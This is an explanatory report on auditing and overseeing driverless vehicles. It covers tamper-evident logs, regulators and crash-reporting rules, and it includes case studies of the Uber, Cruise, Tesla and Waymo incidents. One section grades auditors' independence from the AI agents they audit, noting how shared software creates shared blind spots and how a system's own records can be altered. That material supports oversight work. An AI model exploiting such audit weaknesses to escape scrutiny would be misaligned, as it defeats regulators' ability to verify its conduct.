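A missing record may also have been deleted legally, since the 2022 EU regulation lets new entries overwrite the oldest ones when the storage is full. Crosby and Wallach's tree can label each record with properties such as an expiry date, and keep enough hashes after a deletion to prove that the operator removed only records that the agreed rule allowed. The taxi company could then delete old trips to protect passengers' privacy, but it couldn't pass off the loss of a recent trip as a permitted deletion.

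The EU has far more detailed rules for lorries. The European Commission's *Common Security Mechanisms* (2016) covers tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. It specifies how the parts of a tachograph must authenticate one another and how to protect the integrity and authenticity of downloaded data. Haulage companies have a motive to falsify driving hours, and a taxi company would have at least as strong a motive to falsify its records after a fatal crash. Similar rules for automated vehicles could require signed records and make each taxi send its latest root to the approval authority every minute.

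## Who reviews the records, and how independent are they?

If a regulator held the taxi's latest root, it could prove that someone had altered the log. It would still need the power to act on the records and people to read them. Accident investigators, regulators, test laboratories and private auditors can all review evidence from automated vehicles, but they differ in what they can demand and in who pays them.

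### Investigators who do not assign blame

Congress funds the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), so the board doesn't depend on the companies it investigates or on the regulator that oversaw them. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, and its laboratory can recover data from damaged recorders. It publishes most of the factual evidence, then a report with the probable cause and its recommendations. Federal law bars that report from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but courts may admit the facts investigators collected.

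The board still needs help from the companies involved. It makes the manufacturer and operator "parties" to an investigation because their engineers understand the machine best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. After a taxi crash, the maker's engineers might be the only people who could decode the list of detected objects, so investigators would have to rely on them while checking their work. The board can remove a party that breaks its rules, as it did with Tesla in 2018 after the company published details of a crash still under investigation. Its staff of about 400 covers every mode of transport, so it investigates only a small share of road crashes.

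Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the transport secretary to appoint inspectors, who will identify and reduce the risks of automated vehicles but not establish blame or liability. They will have legal powers to obtain evidence. The government modelled them on Britain's air accident investigators, who publish their reports and work independently although they belong to the transport department. The inspectors will need similar independence, because the transport secretary also authorises the vehicles they investigate.

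### Regulators

A regulator can act on what it finds. NHTSA, which taxpayers also fund, can order any company to answer questions, and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, although makers usually recall vehicles before NHTSA orders them to. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit, which takes a fleet off the road much faster than a contested recall.

A regulator can open an inquiry before a crash happens. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals that Tesla had certified as meeting federal standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. The inquiry, described in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA will examine what process and technical data Tesla relied on, and how far the certification depended on Tesla's own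 view that some standards did not apply.

NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about its certification of the Cybercab, but the public version of Tesla's response contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). NHTSA can judge whether the certification was sound, but nobody outside the agency can check how well it does so.

### Technical services and private auditors

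The approval authority designates the laboratories, called technical services, that run type-approval tests, but the maker usually chooses which one to use and pays it. A technical service has no subpoena power, but it can refuse to issue the test report that the maker needs for approval. The public seldom sees the results. For example, the Dutch file on the approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system is sealed, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

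A laboratory known to be strict could lose customers to a more lenient one. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal, the European Commission proposed in 2016 to end the direct financial link between carmakers and technical services, the laboratories that test their cars. The law the EU passed in 2018 strengthened checks on these laboratories, and let the Commission test cars already on the market and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per vehicle. But it also lets a carmaker's own laboratory act as the technical service for certain listed requirements, provided the laboratory is separate from the staff who design and build the vehicles.

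Private auditors have the weakest position because a company hires them and the contract determines what they can see and publish. Falco's group hoped that insurers and courts would make companies accept such audits, but neither can give an auditor access to a log the company refuses to share.

The draft global technical regulation (GTR) also requires an independent review of the safety case. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers, arguing that external reviewers would be scarce and would need access to proprietary information. It also asks who would be responsible if a reviewer approved the safety case for a vehicle that turned out to be unsafe. Assigning responsibility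 is difficult because a reviewer who faces no liability may be careless, but few firms would review a taxi's safety case for a modest fee if one crash could bankrupt them.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Can it compel data? | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Taxpayers | Yes, by subpoena | Factual evidence and a final report |
| Britain's statutory inspectors | Taxpayers | Yes, under the 2024 act | Reports, if they follow air accident practice |
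| NHTSA | Taxpayers | Yes, by order, with fines for refusal | Crash reports and case notices, with redactions |
| Technical service | The maker | No, but it can withhold its test report | Little or nothing |
| Private auditor | The audited company | No, beyond what the contract allows | Whatever the company agrees to publish |

### Occurrence and periodic reports

Reviewers can only request the log of an incident they know about, so Regulation No. 185 and the parallel GTR require makers to keep reporting after approval, both when a serious event occurs and at regular intervals. The EU's 2022 regulation, as reproduced on EUR-Lex, also specifies which data from vehicles in use makers must report to the approval authority.

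The draft GTR distinguishes "significant" from "critical" occurrences, with thresholds in an annex. The alliance considers these thresholds too broad. One is an injury that needs "medical attention", which could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy. Another is a vehicle that needs towing, and an automated car may need a tow after a slight bump breaks a sensor. The alliance would prefer NHTSA's thresholds, such as transport to hospital. Hospital transport is easier to establish, but using it as the threshold would miss a pedestrian who walked away from the taxi and saw a doctor the next morning.

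By April 2026 the experts had settled their guidance on report templates, confidentiality and publication, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They were still working on examples and metrics for a system operating outside its operational design domain (ODD), such as the taxi driving in snow. A separate proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would define a reportable performance problem as one that affects the system's ability to drive within its declared ODD. An hour of uneventful driving through snow would hardly fit that definition, so it needs its own category.

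In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission suggested classes of occurrence that are easier to measure. It also proposed common rules for auditing safety management systems, and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

### The US Standing General Order

The United States already requires crash reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and applies to companies that NHTSA names and serves with the order. There were 106 such companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

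A company must report a crash if its automated driving system (ADS), or a Level 2 system that a driver supervises, was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The deadline depends on the severity:

- The company has five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs a tow.
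- For other ADS crashes, the company has until the 15th of the following month. It must report those likely to cost more than $1,000 in property damage. It must also report cheaper ones if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The reporting period begins when a company receives an allegation, even an unverified one. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year.

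If the taxi hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h, its operator has to report the crash within five days. If the taxi brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it, causing $900 of damage but no injuries, the operator doesn't have to report it, even though a dozen such crashes would suggest a fault in the software. An hour of driving in snow without a crash also goes unreported. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one, and found that reports of minor damage seldom led to further action. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies.

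NHTSA also declined to collect total mileage. Twelve crashes would be alarming for a fleet that had driven 100,000 km but much less so for one that had driven 10 million km, and readers can't tell from the published reports which is the case. NHTSA says the order is meant to warn it of possible defects, not to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage once it investigates.

The latest amendments reduced the reporting of Level 2 crashes too. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the agency for no longer requiring a report when a Level 2 car needs a tow but the crash meets no other reporting criteria.

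NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but a company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the name of the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), Consumer Reports objects to withholding the written account because it can show researchers how a crash happened. Popa reports that in two fatal crashes, Tesla cars were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports.

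An outsider would also need these three items to check the taxi's approval. A researcher might learn that the taxi had hit someone on a snowy road, but not which software it was running or whether the company thought the taxi was within its limits. NHTSA cannot share the redacted parts with state governments either, so the California officials who could suspend the taxi's permit would have to get them from the company.

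Some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of the reports. The agency replied that this was unnecessary for now and would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. It considers cryptographic audit ledgers, including signed logs, outside the scope of a reporting order. It checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies have failed to report. This can reveal an unreported collision on a busy street, but a police report is unlikely to show that the company wrongly reported the taxi as inside its ODD. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to argue for verification.

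Members of the public can also start a review. On 23 September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones. The agency opened a review 16 days later to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner's evidence was three links to videos. NHTSA can demand the speed logs, which should settle the question if they are genuine.

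### Boeing's employees as the FAA's inspectors

The conflict of interest is greatest when the inspector works for the company being inspected. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

Boeing's own staff did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate this work to a company, whose selected employees check the design against the rules and sign on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff. According to the transport department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans, but had delegated well over four-fifths by November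 2016.

The FAA had practical reasons for delegating work to Boeing employees. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But Boeing decided the pay and promotion of the people who were supposed to represent the FAA.

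Official inquiries found failures in this arrangement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess the work it delegated. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020, 39 per cent of the delegated employees who responded perceived such pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

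In the committee's most telling example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unintended MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, so government reviewers were subject to pressure too.

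Congress changed the law in December 2020 but still lets the FAA delegate approval work to company employees. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve the employees a company selects and assign its own advisers to them. Those employees can contact the FAA directly, and a manager who interferes with their work can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates approval of a new critical feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will respond.

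These changes reduced the conflict but did not remove it. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated staff had reduced opportunities for interference, but warned that retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings.

A taxi maker's internal reviewer could face the same pressure. If one of the company's engineers discovered a month before launch that the taxi could not recognise sleet, a manager might ask for another round of tests instead of a report to the authority. The engineer would be more likely to speak up if they could contact the authority directly and the manager didn't control their salary.

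### Grading an auditor's independence

An auditor may be independent in one respect and not in another. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, propose grading three aspects of independence from 0 to 3. Their protocol is for AI agents that use software tools, but a driverless taxi also acts without a person reviewing each step.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Whose tampering the evidence would expose |
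|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party itself | The same model, tools and hosting | Nobody's, because it is the system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Some tools or hosting, with a different model version | The AI system's, but not the company's |
| 2 | A separate firm that the company pays | At most a cloud service | The company's too, if it alters a record after storing it |
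| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component, and the auditor has its own source of data | The company's, even if it fabricates a record before storing it |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three because, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue, strength in one aspect cannot make up for weakness in another. They reason that a captured auditor will approve anything, shared software has shared blind spots, and altered evidence can support any conclusion.

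An auditor will find fewer of a system's errors if the auditor's own checks tend to fail in the same places. Suppose the taxi's detector misses a tenth of the pedestrians in a set of difficult recordings, and the auditor checks the recordings with another AI detector that also misses a tenth. If the two detectors' misses are independent, the auditor will find 90 of every 100 pedestrians the taxi missed. If the detectors share 90 per cent of their misses because of a common cause, such as training on the same images, the auditor will find only about ten.

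For a vehicle audit, the grades might look like this:

- The taxi company's safety team tests snow detection with the taxi's own software and unsigned logs. It scores 1, 0 and 1, so the audit gets grade 0.
- A technical service that the maker pays uses another vendor's detector, and checks signed logs against roots that an outside witness holds. It scores 2 for each aspect and gets grade 2.
- An NHTSA official reads a crash report under the standing order. The official scores 3 for control and 3 for shared software, but the report is the company's own account and scores 0, so the review gets grade 0. If NHTSA obtained the company's unsigned logs, the grade would rise to 1.

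The last result is harsh but useful. NHTSA's legal independence doesn't help much if it takes a company's account of a crash on trust.

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest minimum grades of 3, 2 and 3 for safety-critical systems. A 3 for evidence requires records from hardware that can prove which software produced them. The EU's requirement for "an anti-tampering design" in automated vehicles doesn't require such proof, so even an NTSB investigation of a taxi that complied with it could get less than a 3 for evidence.

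Ghanem and Al-Bander treat these minimums as placeholders until someone measures real audits, because their own model gives reason to doubt them. They modelled the chance that an audit would find and report a fault that the audited system had missed. They assumed that internal teams report 60 per cent of what they find, outside firms 90 per cent and auditors appointed by a third party 100 per cent. For the faults that are hardest to find, an audit with grades of 3, 2 and 3 succeeded 50.9 per cent of the time. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3, which fails the suggested minimum, did slightly better, at 51.6 per cent.

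The internal team does better than the outside auditor only if it reports at least about 59 per cent of the faults, and the model assumes that it reports 60 per cent. Boeing's silence about one simulator test cannot establish a general rate, but it suggests that internal reporting could be much lower when a report threatens a launch. Giving up outside control on the strength of this model would be unwise.

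The top grade for control is also too broad. An approval authority that reviews a crash of a taxi it approved scores 3, the same as an accident investigator, even though it would be judging its own decision. The scale doesn't measure competence either.

The grades also don't measure whether the auditor examines the right thing. The protocol partly addresses this by requiring a separate statement of what each record covers and excludes. For NHTSA's crash data, that statement would list minor collisions in which another car hit the taxi as excluded.

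### The dispute over access

Makers accept that regulators need some technical information but worry about how much they must disclose and to how many people. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that a safety case reveals design choices and test methods that took years to develop. Other documents reveal suppliers, fleet performance and the causes of incidents. The alliance wants authorities to request only the minimum, make every reviewer sign a confidentiality agreement and publish redacted versions.

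It also proposes that assessors disregard what they have learnt from a competitor's system. That would prevent a laboratory from passing on one company's methods to another, but it could waste useful experience. An assessor who had seen one company's taxi misclassify sleet as rain would have good reason to test the next company's taxi for the same fault.

The other concern is litigation. In American civil cases, unlike those in most other countries, lawyers for an injured person can demand a wide range of internal documents. The alliance fears that, under an absolute duty not to cause collisions, an engineer's honest analysis of a crash could serve as an admission that the company broke the law.

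The rule for NTSB reports suggests a compromise. A court could refuse to admit the company's analysis of why the taxi braked late but still admit the log, the images and the software version. Engineers could then write frankly, but the injured pedestrian would have to pay an expert to repeat the analysis. Few people could afford that unless a lawyer expected a large award and covered the fee.

Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that would otherwise stay private. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) describes a fatal crash case in which Tesla tried to keep crash data from the court. The jury found the company partly liable and ordered it to pay more than $200 million. A blanket ban on using safety records in court would have protected the company and left the victims worse off.

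The case for secrecy depends on the type of information. The taxi's source code and the details of its training data are valuable to competitors, and an authority can examine them without publishing them. A written account of a crash may contain a few sentences about how the software works, which the company could remove. A yes-or-no answer on whether the taxi was outside its ODD would probably reveal little to a competitor, since the company has to tell passengers that it doesn't operate in snow. NHTSA could stop accepting confidentiality claims for that answer and for the version name without exposing much of anyone's technology.

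Under Britain's 2024 act, the company responsible for an automated vehicle can commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding information it should have disclosed. Senior managers can also be liable, and the maximum sentence is higher if the offence leads to a death or serious injury. A taxi company that knew its cameras failed to detect sleet could still keep the details from its competitors, but it would have to disclose them to the authority deciding whether the taxi was safe.

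## What have investigations of real crashes shown?

A law against withholding safety information works only if someone notices that information is missing. In the four American cases below, accident investigators, regulators, victims' lawyers and a school district each had to reconstruct what a car had done. Three cases involve automated driving systems (ADS), and the fourth involves Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver has to supervise.

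### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental ADS hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at 72 km/h and hit her at 63 km/h. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise, but she looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again only about a second before it.

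The car had recorded much more than an ordinary crash recorder would. Its records included the ADS's log of detected objects, video from inside and outside the car, and a log of the tablet the supervisor used. Uber held nearly all of this data. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber gave investigators a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators found the car's recorded motion consistent with data from Volvo's own modules. But those modules had no data on what Uber's software had perceived, so the investigators depended on Uber for that.

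NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline based on the playback:

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified the woman as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
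| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software first detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 28 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared, the software's limit. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. Movement can't be calculated from a single position, so after each change she appeared stationary. When the software kept a classification long enough to track her again, it treated her as travelling along the next lane, like other traffic. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

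The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because the company was worried about false alarms. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. By a rough calculation, the impact speed would still have been about 50 km/h without the delay, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. The errors of the previous four seconds therefore mattered more than the delay.

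Uber had also arranged for Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably optimistic.

The supervisor told investigators that she had been using the ADS's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its supervisors among the contributing factors.

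Uber could have discovered the problem earlier by auditing its video recordings. The camera facing the supervisor showed that she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on that trip. She had completed the same route 73 times. Uber's managers seldom checked such video unless someone had reported an infraction, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched hers. When managers did check, they found phone violations by 18 supervisors in less than a year.

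A check of the approved limits would not have helped. The car was within its operational design domain (ODD), driving on a mapped road in dry weather and keeping to Uber's maximum of 45 mph (72 km/h). It killed someone because nobody had dealt with a common event inside that domain.

The timeline shows each classification but not why the software chose it. The video could also have misled a reviewer who relied on it alone into concluding that no human driver could have avoided the woman. She becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, but when police returned to the site at the same time of night, an officer driving the car could see a colleague standing in for her from 194 metres away.

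Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing nine months later in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h and with two employees in each car. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and braked at once in an emergency. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on as well.

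The authorities changed less. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make developers submit safety assessments before testing, and that Arizona have experts review applications. But as of January 2026, Arizona still relied on companies' own certification. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it. Cruise later explained that the automated driving system (ADS) had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact. Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it put the injured pedestrian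 in more danger.

The taxi recorded all of this. A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging, but the 14-second clip that Cruise received within minutes did not include it. Cruise soon had both the car and the data, because police let it take the taxi back to its premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the short clip.

Cruise and General Motors hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what the company had told the authorities. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a detailed timeline of the following day, 3 October:

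- At 3:45 am, an engineer told colleagues that the taxi had moved after the collision, apparently with the pedestrian underneath.
- At 6 am, more than 100 employees attended a meeting that discussed this.
- At 10:30 am, Cruise briefed NHTSA. The video kept freezing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.
- At 11:30 am, Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), again without mentioning it.
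- At 1:40 pm, Cruise sent NHTSA the full video.
- At 2:37 pm, Cruise filed its crash report with NHTSA, which left out the dragging.

Cruise's staff had planned to play the video and wait for questions. Notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting show that a company lawyer considered the taxi's movement the "biggest issue". NHTSA's staff discovered the dragging when they watched the video themselves. A week later, Cruise filed an updated report stating that there was nothing new. A paralegal had prepared it, and there is no sign that a lawyer reviewed it. The dragging first appeared in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

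The DMV didn't receive the full video until 13 October. It had asked for footage from nine cameras three days earlier, but at a meeting on the 13th Cruise showed a longer video from six, without the views that showed the dragging most clearly. The officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not disclosed the second movement, which the DMV said it had learnt about from another agency.

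Quinn Emanuel could not determine what the DMV had seen on 3 October. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered playing the full video, but the officials remembered one that ended when the taxi first stopped. An examination of the computer was inconclusive. The firm didn't interview the officials, and it left the question of whether the vehicles were safe to engineers. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them.

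In January 2024, Cruise confirmed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating it, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident*. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and California's utilities commission $112,500. A review by a law firm that Cruise had chosen and paid reached a milder conclusion than prosecutors did, although it also made many of the embarrassing facts public.

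Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision. The suspension probably hurt the company more than the fines, which totaled about $2.1 million. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

The recording was complete and unaltered, so better cameras or cryptography would not have prevented this failure. The DMV needed a way to get the recording without asking Cruise. If taxis had to send collision video to every authority that licensed them as soon as they had a connection, a company's choice of camera angles or a frozen video call would matter much less.

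### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

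Because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, McGee was legally the driver throughout. The parties disputed whether Tesla's design and marketing had contributed to the crash, and the car's data was important evidence.

According to evidence at the trial, the car had assembled a file of video and sensor data about the crash, sent it to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it could not find such a file. The lawyers hired an expert, who copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer, recovered data from traces of the deleted file and showed that Tesla had received it. Tesla then found the file on its own servers and told the jury that it had made an honest mistake.

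The plaintiffs could prove the file existed only because the car still contained traces of it. If McGee had scrapped the car or newer data had overwritten the traces, Tesla's statement would have been hard to challenge. If the police or another outsider had kept a signed receipt for each upload, the expert's work would have been unnecessary.

The data confirmed that Autopilot had been steering. It also showed that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control and was central to Tesla's defence. The plaintiffs' expert said that Autopilot had stayed on even though the car's map data marked the road as one where automatic steering should be restricted. If so, the car had data about a limit but did not enforce it. The driverless taxi would have a similar problem if its map showed the edge of its approved area but nothing stopped it from driving on.

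In August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for judgment in its favour or a new trial, but Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, supported the appeal in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). The group argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The opposing view is that the damages punish Tesla for its own conduct, which the court can judge separately from McGee's. The appeal could remove most of the award without changing what the trial revealed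 about the data.

The lawsuit was slow and narrow as a safety investigation, with a verdict more than six years after the crash. The jury had to decide who was responsible and how much they should pay, not explain why the software behaved as it did or recommend a repair. The court ordered Tesla to pay damages but not to change Autopilot. But without the lawsuit, the public might never have learnt that the file had survived.

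### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 to 2026

When an American school bus lets children on or off, its red lights flash, an arm with a stop sign swings out, and other traffic must stop and wait. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a driverless Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA says the taxi first stopped, then crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm.

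NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) confirms that this media report prompted the agency's inquiry, which began in October. The taxi had not hit anyone, so the federal reporting order did not require Waymo to report the incident.

The best outside evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school buses carried cameras to catch drivers who passed them illegally. The school district could prove from its video, without access to Waymo's data, that a Waymo taxi had passed a bus. But the video could not show whether the taxi had failed to detect the bus's lights or had detected them and driven on. Only Waymo had the records that might show which had happened.

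By November the district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. An NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it had developed a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had finished updating its fleet a week earlier, on 17 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

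In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a defect that in some circumstances caused a taxi that had stopped or was stopping for a bus to move off again before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its arm. The bus cameras had shown what the taxis did, and Waymo's account suggests that at least some of them responded to the bus at first but did not wait long enough.

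The new software had been in use for more than three weeks by the time of the recall. Under self-certification, no authority had to test it first. The incidents continued, and the district had counted 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026). NTSB then opened its own investigation, with Waymo and the school district as parties. As of September 2026, NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The total number is redacted in the public version of its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo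 replied that it had received no citations since March.

The later incidents show that the update did not completely solve the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the three months before an update and 15 in the nine months after it. Most would have happened after the update, yet the monthly rate would have halved. If the fleet also drove more miles near schools in the later period, the improvement would be even greater. To judge the update, an outsider would need to know the number of incidents, their dates and how often the taxis encountered stopped buses. Waymo could probably work out the last figure from its logs, but the public does not have them.

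Waymo's statement about citations is also inconclusive. A taxi receives a citation only if someone sees the violation and the police act on it. Schools also close for the summer, and many buses elsewhere may have no cameras. A log of every encounter with a school bus would be better evidence, provided an outsider could check some of the entries against video from the buses.

NHTSA learnt from television about the danger in Atlanta, where the children were unharmed. The regulator finds out much sooner when a taxi hits someone. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and submitted the required report five days later. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

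### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did a record exist? | Did the reviewer obtain it? | Did it explain the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Yes, including classifications and predicted paths | Yes, with Uber's help | Largely, but not why the classifications kept changing |
| Cruise | Yes, including video of the dragging | NHTSA did within a day, the DMV after 11 days | Yes, with the company's technical analysis |
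| Tesla | Yes, on Tesla's servers and partly in the car | The plaintiffs did, after an expert recovered it | Partly; it showed what the system and the driver were doing |
| Waymo | Yes, on bus cameras and in the company's records | NHTSA has video and asked Waymo for its data | Partly; the cause of the later incidents is still under investigation |

In all four cases, the company held the most detailed data. Access to it depended more on whether the company cooperated and whether the reviewer knew what to ask for, and a missing recorder was never the main obstacle. The NTSB got a good explanation from Uber's data, which had no cryptographic protection, because Uber supplied the data and Volvo's modules supported part of it. That evidence would score only 1 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence, but a low score does not mean the evidence is false.

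Evidence from outside the company was valuable in every case. Streaming records contradicted the supervisor's account in Tempe, and another agency alerted the DMV to the dragging. Traces in the car's own computer contradicted Tesla's account, and cameras on buses revealed Waymo's problem. An authority that relied only on the companies' written reports would have missed or misunderstood much of this. Authorities should therefore collect some evidence of their own before a crash happens, for example by arranging access to video from buses and traffic cameras.

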